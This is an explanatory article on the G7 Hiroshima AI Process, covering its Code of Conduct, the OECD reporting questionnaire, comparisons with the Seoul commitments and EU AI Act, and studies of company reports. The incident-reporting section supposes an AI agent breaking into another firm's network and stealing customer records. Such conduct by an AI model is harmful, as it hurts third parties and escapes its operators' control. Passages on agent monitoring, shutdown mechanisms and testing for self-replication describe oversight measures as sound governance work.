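# Assessments and criticisms of the Hiroshima AI Process

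## What is the Hiroshima AI Process, and what does it ask of AI developers?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a G7 initiative on advanced artificial intelligence. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union began it in May 2023, when Japan held the group's rotating presidency. It has since produced Guiding Principles, a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which those organisations publicly describe how they apply the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers.

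### From the Hiroshima summit to the policy framework

On 20 May 2023, at their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders announced a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request. The group would discuss subjects ranging from copyright to disinformation, according to the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023). In their communiqué, the leaders created the Hiroshima AI Process and told their ministers to hold the discussions before the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group of experts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduces the passage in its guide for companies, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

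The G7's digital ministers (2023) published a first list of ten possible principles on 7 September. The final list had an eleventh, under which developers should manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and intellectual property. The final list also added the condition "where technically feasible" to watermarking, the practice of marking AI output so that people can recognise it. It replaced "alignment with" international technical standards with their adoption "where appropriate", and added incident reporting, absent in September, to the item on information sharing.

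The G7's leaders (2023) welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, and called on developers to commit to the code. The two documents have the same eleven headings but differ in the detail under them. Under the heading on risk, for instance, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* call for internal and external testing, and the code adds a list of dangers to test for, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

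On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers (2023) endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four elements:

- An OECD report on generative AI, which the OECD drafted that summer as a survey of the risks and opportunities that G7 members thought most pressing.
- The Guiding Principles. By December these came in two versions, one for developers and one for "all AI actors", a group that takes in the companies and people who use AI. The second version extends the eleven principles to everyone, as far as they are relevant, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use.
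- The Code of Conduct, for developers only.
- Project-based cooperation with bodies such as the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, including a contest for ideas to counter disinformation.

The ministers also agreed on a work plan to seek support from governments outside the G7 and propose ways to monitor what companies did with the code. The effort to gain outside support led Japan to start the Friends Group in May 2024.

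### Guidance for the meantime

The code is soft law, meaning rules that states or organisations endorse but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Its opening paragraph describes it as "voluntary guidance". Ignoring the code is not itself illegal, although the same conduct by a developer may break a binding law, such as a data protection statute.

The G7 leaders presented both October texts as interim guidance. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on organisations to follow its actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Much of the later criticism concerns this clause, which sets no deadline for governments and leaves open whether the lasting rules should be statutes. In September, the ministers had listed legal frameworks, voluntary commitments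 and combinations of the two as acceptable ways for each country to proceed.

That freedom makes interoperability important. Interoperability here means the degree to which work done to meet one jurisdiction's AI rules also helps meet another's. It is high if a company can test a model once and give much the same file to authorities in Tokyo and Brussels, and low if each authority wants different tests under different definitions, even where both have the same aim. In their December statement, the ministers stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" and accepted in the same sentence that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members".

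### The 11 actions

The code is meant for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it as well as companies. All of them should apply the actions in proportion to the risk. In plain words, the 11 actions are:

1. **Find and reduce risks throughout a system's life.** Developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones. Methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to discover its weaknesses. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several stages, particularly before release. Developers "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; interference with critical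 infrastructure; models that replicate themselves or train other models; bias and discrimination; disinformation and other threats to democratic values; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.
2. **Watch for weaknesses and misuse after release.** The G7 encourages developers "to consider" letting outsiders find and report problems, for example by paying bounties. They should keep records of reported incidents and fix what they find.
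3. **Publish what systems can and cannot do.** Transparency reports should accompany "all new significant releases". They should include details of safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of red-teaming.
4. **Share information about incidents and dangers.** Developers should "work towards" exchanging evaluation reports, security information and attempts to get round safeguards with one another and with governments, civil society and academia. Intellectual property stays protected.
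5. **Adopt risk management policies and disclose them.** These include privacy policies that cover users' prompts and the system's outputs. Staff should know their duties under the policies.
6. **Invest in security.** This covers buildings and networks as well as threats from insiders. Developers should keep model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in a secure environment with limited access.
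7. **Help people recognise AI-generated content.** Developers should build watermarks or similar mechanisms "where technically feasible". The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user.
8. **Give priority to research on safety and social risks.** Developers "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in" such research, on subjects that range from the protection of children to the climate impact of AI.
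9. **Build AI for the world's greatest problems.** The G7 names the climate crisis, global health and education, and asks developers to support digital literacy too.
10. **Help write international technical standards, and use them "where appropriate".** Watermarking, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting are among the subjects.
11. **Manage training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.** The G7 encourages "appropriate safeguards" for privacy and for copyright-protected content, and adds that organisations should comply with the law that applies to them.

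Most of the code's verbs are "should" or "are encouraged to". "Commit" appears in a few places, notably under actions 1 and 8, and qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible" appear throughout. The strongest sentence, which comes before the list of actions, states that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that help terrorists or criminals, weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, or create substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The code sets no numerical thresholds for these harms and no penalties. It is "a living document" that the G7 will review and update as necessary.

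### How companies report

In the code, the G7 governments promised to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms". Under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers adopted the *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) at Verona and Trento on 15 March. In it, they undertook to monitor, with OECD support, how organisations that had committed to the code applied it. They wanted to foster accountability and learn whether the code had any effect.

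The OECD piloted a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Participants included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. Several leading developers also helped shape the questions. The task force listed in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, alongside research institutes and the safety organisation SaferAI. After the pilot, the OECD was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, and to shorten the text where it could.

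The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025. Its first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, each corresponding to particular actions in the code. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, keeps the sections and has 31 numbered questions.

| Section | Actions of the code | Questions, first version | Questions, version 2.0 |
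|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |

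Most of the original questions were open-ended. One asked how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and left the respondent to decide what "unreasonable" meant and how much to write. Others combined several questions. The one on information security had five parts, ranging from storing model weights to detecting insider threats. A few were yes-or-no questions with room to explain. The OECD estimated that the questionnaire would take three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily a company could gather the information, and told respondents to leave out confidential data.

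Respondents must answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes each submission in full. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) gives 15 April 2025 as the date for the first reports and notes that the OECD would check them for completeness and working links, but not for substance. By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had reports online.

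Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand", with their names and logos. The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD invites yearly updates, and its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires respondents to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months to stay on the page. The OECD may also remove an organisation that ignores a request for further information, gives answers it does not believe to be true, or acts in a manner "not in line with its submission".

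### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The aim was to attract a wider range of respondents, especially small and medium-sized firms.

Respondents to the OECD's new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, first choose one or more roles. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products or services on top of models, and deployers put those products to use, as a bank might with a customer service assistant. All respondents receive the same questionnaire, in which symbols show the roles for which the OECD recommends each question. It recommends 22 of the 31 questions for companies that only deploy AI. The question about sources of training data is the only one it recommends for model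 developers alone.

Small firms fill in the same form as Microsoft or OpenAI. The format should make this easier for them, since most questions now begin with boxes to tick and many offer "not applicable" as an answer. A firm that rents its AI from a larger company can also tick a box saying that its supplier handles a given part of cybersecurity under contract. The question about the organisation's size is optional. Many of the 31 questions still have lettered follow-ups that need written answers. One is about who has the authority to release a system and what evidence that person needs first.

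The tick-box lists also include outside standards and codes that a respondent may already follow, such as the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The first version of the questionnaire had no question specifically about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy and use tools such as web browsers or payment services. Question 14 now asks whether the organisation develops or deploys them and, if so, how it controls them. The choices include limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, logs, and "Not currently implemented". Other questions cover the risks when several agents interact, the means to interrupt an agent during a task, and whether users learn that a system is making purchases or sending messages on their behalf.

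Organisations can submit reports at any time. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis of the answers.

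## Does it help national rules fit together, or repeat what other agreements already say?

The G7 ministers wanted the Hiroshima AI Process to make national AI rules more interoperable. Two legal scholars in Japan, Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University, have made the fullest argument that the Code of Conduct can do this. Their first version, *Shaping Global AI Governance*, was published in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Microsoft, which files Hiroshima reports, funded the paper. The later journal version, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), found "a high degree of interoperability" between the Code's principles and the frameworks of G7 members.

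The two scholars reason that a developer selling across the G7, where most companies that build advanced AI have their headquarters, must pay for compliance several times if each government requires its own tests and paperwork. They argue that the Code can serve as a common point of reference because members' existing rules and guidelines already cover much the same ground. Some of this alignment could happen without new laws. Companies may follow the Code as good governance or to prepare for later regulation, buyers may write it into contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm.

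Legislators could do more. A parliament can cite the Code in a statute, copy its content, or bring particular provisions into line with it.

### What became of the five routes

In 2024 CSIS described how the Hiroshima AI Process could be incorporated into national rules in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the plans this proposal relied on have since changed or collapsed.

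Canada was then considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa hoped the Act would turn the Code's principles into enforceable rules, but the bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Canada still has a voluntary code for generative AI from September 2023, which, like the Hiroshima Code, was a stopgap for a law. Its stated purpose, quoted in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), was to set out measures for companies to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA.

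In Washington, the two scholars saw openings in some 80 draft bills and in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the day the G7 published the Code. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, his science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke about "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration has also proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulators. It had not become law by July 2026, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

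A further executive order, dated 2 June 2026, relies on a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The framework was still secret on 9 September, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Other governments can hardly align their rules with the framework until it is published.

CSIS suggested only that the United Kingdom "might leverage" the Code in future rules. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had published no bill by the end of 2025.

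The EU has gone furthest with binding rules. CSIS pointed to the codes of practice required under its AI Act, because the Act requires the European Commission's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when organising them. The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its subjects include transparency, copyright, security and severe risks, which the Hiroshima Code also covers. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Hiroshima Code's first action has a similar list, so a developer can probably use much of the same test evidence for both.

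Under the EU's AI Act, a provider gets no automatic legal credit for following the G7's text, and a promise to follow it is not enough to show compliance. The provider can rely on the EU's own code of practice, follow harmonised European standards, or show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

Japan is the clearest example of a country aligning its rules with the process, but it also launched the process, and the rules it aligned are voluntary, like the process itself. Its ministries built the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI into the AI Guidelines for Business, which they published in April 2024. The ruling party was then discussing a stricter law, with seven required measures for developers of powerful models, including outside checks for vulnerabilities. The AI law that the Diet passed in May 2025 is much lighter and has no penalties. It directs the government to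 prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, and the Hiroshima texts are the obvious candidates for those norms.

### The objection from vagueness

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, doubted within days of the Code's publication that it could guide national legislation. In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, he starts with the phrase "risk-based approach", which means that developers should act in proportion to risk. The G7 gives no method for assessing risks or sorting them into tiers, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to follow the Code.

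He also objected that some of the principles are already law. Data protection and copyright statutes bind developers whatever the G7 recommends, but the eleventh action mentions compliance with "applicable legal frameworks" only at the end, which he called an apparent afterthought. He would have started with a renewed commitment from governments to enforce those laws. He considered the ninth action, on the world's greatest challenges, a political aspiration that most developers would struggle to show they had met. He merged and cut the principles until five remained: risk management, transparency, exchange of information about incidents, security, and the marking of AI-generated content. He found most of the value in the Code's finer detail, such as the list of dangers to test for and the suggested contents of transparency reports.

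The EU and the United Kingdom both endorsed the Code in October 2023, although the EU was finishing a comprehensive AI statute and the UK was taking what Sanchez-Graells called "an entirely deregulatory approach". He took this as a sign that the text leaves regulators so much room that it needs much more work before it means anything in practice. His example of such work was Biden's executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

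This weakens the evidence for the CSIS argument, because overlap with a loosely worded text is easy to find. Such overlap shows that governments have the same concerns, but a test report written for Japanese regulators may still not satisfy EU regulators. Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept part of the criticism. In the CSIS version they write that the Code "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance", and they propose a second edition with a glossary and a criterion for what counts as an "advanced" system, such as the amount of computation used in training. They also want a way to rank systems by potential harm, perhaps borrowed from the EU, and standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents.

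They therefore defend the process mostly for its potential. This argument is partly convincing, because a loose text that every G7 government accepts can be tightened later, and the governments might not have agreed on a precise one in five months. The OECD has since supplied one of the items they list, a common format for company reports.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the EU AI Act

The Code overlaps little with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including China, and the EU issued at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In the declaration, governments express particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and encourage developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but they don't list actions for developers to take. Later summits moved further away from such a list. MeriTalk reported that the 2026 New Delhi declaration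 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures".

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies initially made around the Seoul summit in May 2024, clearly repeat parts of the Code. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with eight "best practices": red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated content, reporting publicly on capabilities and limits, researching social risks, and using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. Each matches one of the Code's actions. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from companies in July 2023 had covered the same eight subjects, so some developers were making these promises for the second time at Seoul.

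The companies at Seoul added a procedure for severe risks. Each must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models are to crossing them. If it cannot keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model. The Hiroshima Code has no such procedure, only a general sentence that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks. However, the Code covers personal data, copyright and bias, which the Seoul text barely mentions.

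The governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit treated the Hiroshima Code and companies' new commitments as complementary. In the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI*, ten countries and the EU stressed interoperability, agreed to keep supporting practical use of the Code, and took note of the commitments.

The AI Act goes well beyond both in what developers must disclose. Bommasani and colleagues, a group from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, counted how many of 100 transparency indicators each of six policies required. The Hiroshima Code matched 12 and the AI Act 30, so at least 18 of the Act's requirements have no counterpart in the Code. The gap is widest on what goes into a model, such as data and energy, where the Act matched nine indicators and the Code none. The count dates from February 2024 and uses the text of the Act before its formal adoption. The study also gives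 some support to the case for interoperability, since five of the six policies called for descriptions of a model's limitations and of the steps taken to reduce risk. The researchers argued that a standard report could lower the cost of meeting such overlapping requirements.

| | Whom it addresses | Risks covered | Risk thresholds | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Mainly severe risks from frontier AI; also rights, fairness and privacy | None | No consequence specified |
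| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | Organisations developing advanced AI | Severe risks, plus bias, privacy, copyright and threats to democracy | None | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Severe risks from frontier models | Each company sets its own | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that place models on the EU market | Systemic risks, plus transparency and copyright | Extra duties presumed above 10^25 training operations; signatories of the code of practice also define risk tiers | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

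### One incident under four sets of rules

Incident reporting shows how much of a developer's work can carry over. Suppose a company releases a powerful model, and an AI agent built on it breaks into another firm's network and steals customer records.

The Bletchley Declaration doesn't specify what an AI developer should do after a break-in. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer should record the incident, fix the weakness and "work towards" sharing information with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society. But the G7 does not define an incident, name an office to receive the report or set a deadline, so a company that tells a few competitors six months later could reasonably claim to have followed the Code.

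The Seoul commitments have no separate duty to report incidents. The company promised to work toward information sharing and to give, "as appropriate", details it cannot publish to trusted bodies, including its home government. If the break-in shows that the model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds, the company must follow the process it set in advance, which may mean withdrawing the model.

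Under the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days from learning that the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

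One internal record of the break-in would work for all of these and for Canada's voluntary code, under which developers maintain a database of reported incidents. In this case, Habuka and Socol de la Osa are right that common rules save work. But the developer must still learn from EU law what to report, to whom and by when, and the Code does not help with that.

### Another form to fill in, or a common one?

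Practitioners disagreed about this at the Paris AI summit on 10 February 2025, three days after the OECD opened the Reporting Framework. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) quotes two of them. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI developer Silo AI, said voluntary commitments might bridge the gap between practice and legislation but were "adding yet another complexity" that practitioners had to spend time on. The Canadian company Cohere had just published its response to the Seoul commitments. Its response concentrated on privacy, security, data and languages, while others wrote about what Sara Hooker, then Cohere's head of research, called "more sci fi, long-term risks". Hooker wished luck to the policymakers who had to reconcile the responses, and credited the OECD with "standardizing some of the questions to ask".

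Lisa Soder of Interface, a European think tank, thought standard questions would not be enough. She said that companies' responses to the Seoul pledges were full of phrases such as "we may decide" to share information, and that governments should consider putting the commitments into law.

Hooker's point is fair for the Hiroshima process. The Seoul companies each designed their own document, whereas everyone who reports to the OECD answers the same questionnaire. But she was speaking before the OECD had published any reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, writes that an OECD analysis of the first 20 reports found wide variation, partly because the form had so little structure. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should reduce that problem. As for Sarlin's complaint, the OECD estimates that each questionnaire takes three to four hours, which suggests that the form is a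 small burden. Keeping several overlapping sets of promises consistent probably takes longer.

The OECD states above the published Hiroshima reports that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". This rules out the strongest form of interoperability, in which one regulator accepts another's approval. A weaker form is still possible, because a company can reuse its answers in other filings and regulators can read them.

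The reports also suggest that influence runs mainly from EU law to the Hiroshima Process. According to Hersey's account of the OECD's analysis, companies emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to AI governance. Lawyers use the term "Brussels effect" when firms apply EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper than several. If that is happening with AI, a binding law is achieving much of what Habuka and Socol de la Osa wanted the Code to achieve, and the questionnaire is one place where companies describe the result.

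### Two more agreements in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees all three. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The first layer repeats much of the Hiroshima Code's action on testing, including testing for chemical and biological threats. The accord adds the board committee, and its commitment to an external audit is firmer than the Code's call for a mix of internal and independent testing. Mascellino's account of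 the two-page text mentions neither the G7 nor the Code.

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) credits "the Hiroshima process", the Seoul commitments and several other meetings and appeals with laying groundwork for cooperation. It does not mention the Code of Conduct or the OECD's questionnaire. The Dutch list of signatories includes four G7 countries: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

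Many of the promises repeat existing ones. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, as the Code's third action already recommends. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than anything in the Code. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results in a standard format. The OECD's website already holds company reports in a standard format, though these describe practices and seldom provide comparable test results. Unless the repository is linked to the OECD's website, developers will have to file in one more place. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have signed the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Paris Call, and both filed new Hiroshima reports in 2026.

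The Paris signatories recognise "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" so that everyone classifies incidents in the same way, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Two and a half years earlier, CSIS had recommended a clear format for sharing information about incidents.

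## Can a voluntary code that nobody enforces change what developers do?

No regulator can fine a developer for ignoring the Code of Conduct, and the G7 has not set up an office to look for breaches. The OECD makes sure that reports are complete, but states above them that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content and that the reporting organisations alone are responsible for its accuracy.

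The only sanction is removal from the HAIP Brand page, for example after a false answer or a missed yearly update. Since the OECD does not check whether answers are true, a journalist, employee or rival would probably have to expose a false one. A missed update is easier to spot. Of the 20 organisations that reported by the end of May 2025, six, including SoftBank and the Israeli company AI21, had not filed again by 19 November 2026.

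### How the Code could work without penalties

Supporters expect the process to work in other ways, beginning inside the company. The first questionnaire covered topics from insider threats to watermarks and digital literacy, so no single department in a large firm could answer it. Whoever coordinates the report has to ask the security, legal and research teams what they do, and may discover that two teams define an incident differently or that nobody is responsible for handling one. Managers then have a reason to fix the problem before the company publishes the answer under its name.

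After publication, business customers can compare suppliers, and competitors can copy good ideas. At a Tokyo event in November 2025, Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who has driven much of the process, described the aim as a cycle in which openness builds trust, which brings in business.

The Code could also acquire legal force indirectly, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue. A bank that buys an AI service can write the Code into the contract, so that a supplier that ignores it is in breach. A government can favour bidders that have filed a report. In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. A judge deciding what was reasonable may look at industry standards, and the Code could plausibly count as one because every G7 government endorsed it. The developer's report could also be evidence if it describes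 precautions that the company never took.

The Code's vagueness weakens this argument, because a defendant can usually claim to have done what was "appropriate". Legal risk may also make companies less candid, since a lawyer who expects the report to be used in court will advise the company to write less. The Tokyo and Brookings studies described below mention no lawsuit or contract dispute that turned on the Code, so its legal force is still only predicted.

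### What the participants say they gained

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) gives the closest look at the effects inside companies. The three Japanese academics asked to interview all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025, and 11 agreed: seven Japanese companies plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and all spoke anonymously and for themselves, not their employers.

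Many of them said that preparing the report had improved coordination between departments, even when they had written it for outsiders. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new material. Several Japanese companies had trouble explaining the exercise to the departments whose help they needed.

Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* records more specific accounts from eight companies at the November event. Naohiro Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone at the Japanese AI company ABEJA since 2020, said that the harder questions made him notice things he had overlooked. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten found that many of the company's existing IT controls could be extended to AI. At Fujitsu, Momoko Hosono gathered answers from research, ethics, quality and security teams as well as overseas offices.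 Her account suggests that the OECD's estimate of three to four hours covers little more than filling in the form. Muneki Nemoto of the telecommunications group NTT reported more inquiries from institutional investors after the company presented its work at events.

Koichi Takagi of KDDI, another telecommunications company, found a faster method. He replaced "your organization" in each question with KDDI's name and had ChatGPT draft the answers, which colleagues then reviewed. This was sensible, because much of the information was already public. But the internal benefits come from having to ask colleagues awkward questions, and a company that starts from a chatbot's draft may ask fewer of them.

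These accounts are believable but come from volunteers, some of whom had other reasons to take part. Miho Naganuma said that NEC joined partly because it expected the process to shape future Japanese policy. None of the eight speakers said their company had delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the questionnaire. The evidence supports the modest claim that writing a report helps some companies organise and review what they already do.

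Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, later surveyed organisations that had filed reports. They asked whether filing had helped bring about changes to internal policy, with the choices yes, maybe and no. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the questionnaire in an annex, but the published findings give no count of the answers.

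### What the reports contain

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), examined the first 20 reports and described its results as preliminary. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms concentrated on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Organisations with highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most respondents told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical marks. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.

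This is a useful inventory of what companies describe. The OECD (2025) went further when it announced the inventory, claiming that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports cannot establish that, because nobody has checked them. The OECD's statement that transparency is "becoming a norm" also calls for caution, because the OECD runs the scheme and wants more companies to join, and twenty volunteers are too few to show a norm.

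The Brookings and CDT researchers were more critical. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 responses to their survey. They recruited a convenience sample through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results can't be generalized to the AI industry. Even among these respondents, whom the researchers could reach through their own networks, about half knew of the framework but not in detail.

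The reports ranged from 9 pages, by the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, to 60, by Microsoft, but length indicated little about substance. The second-longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Companies often described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show how well these worked. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. The researchers partly blame the form, because companies could truthfully answer many of its questions by saying that they did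 something, without explaining how.

They also found that developers under the most public scrutiny, which have the staff to answer at length, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they controlled.

Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are unrestricted donors, and states that donations did not influence the findings. All three companies had filed reports that the study assessed. Joshua Meltzer co-wrote the study as a Brookings fellow and had become a principal for global AI policy at Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. The study's criticisms apply to large developers as much as to anyone, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but these connections are relevant when weighing recommendations that keep the scheme voluntary.

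### One question, two answers

Two reports filed within minutes of each other on 15 April 2025 show how far answers could differ, most clearly on the opening question about how a company defines and classifies risks.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers one question with a single sentence that refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's online Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers are also one-sentence referrals. Some say more, such as the answer on training, where Anthropic explains that all staff learn about its policy on severe risks when they join.

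OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in several paragraphs. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before further development. The company also classes risks as acceptable, in need of reduction or unacceptable, but does not say where the boundaries lie. It lists eight areas of concern, from privacy to help with chemical attacks.

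OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before launch. It also said that two independent groups, METR and Apollo, had tested another of its models. Outsiders can check such statements, since METR and Apollo could contradict them. But the figures only show how much testing was done, and readers have to open the linked documents to learn what the testers found.

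Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. From those two answers nobody could tell their practices apart.

Anthropic's hub may hold more detail than OpenAI's answers, so Anthropic does not necessarily disclose less. But the hub changes. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page, which has the section on identifying risks, now describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI signed in September 2025. Someone who follows the April answer to that page today therefore reads later text, and would need an archived copy to see what Anthropic was telling the G7 at the time.

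### The dispute over ranking

If the reports were comparable and someone had checked them, a customer could choose the more careful supplier. Ema and colleagues tried out a version of this idea on 3 June 2025 at a University of Tokyo meeting with most of their interviewees, along with officials and academics. They presented a sample ranking and criteria for evaluating the reports, and some participants objected strongly.

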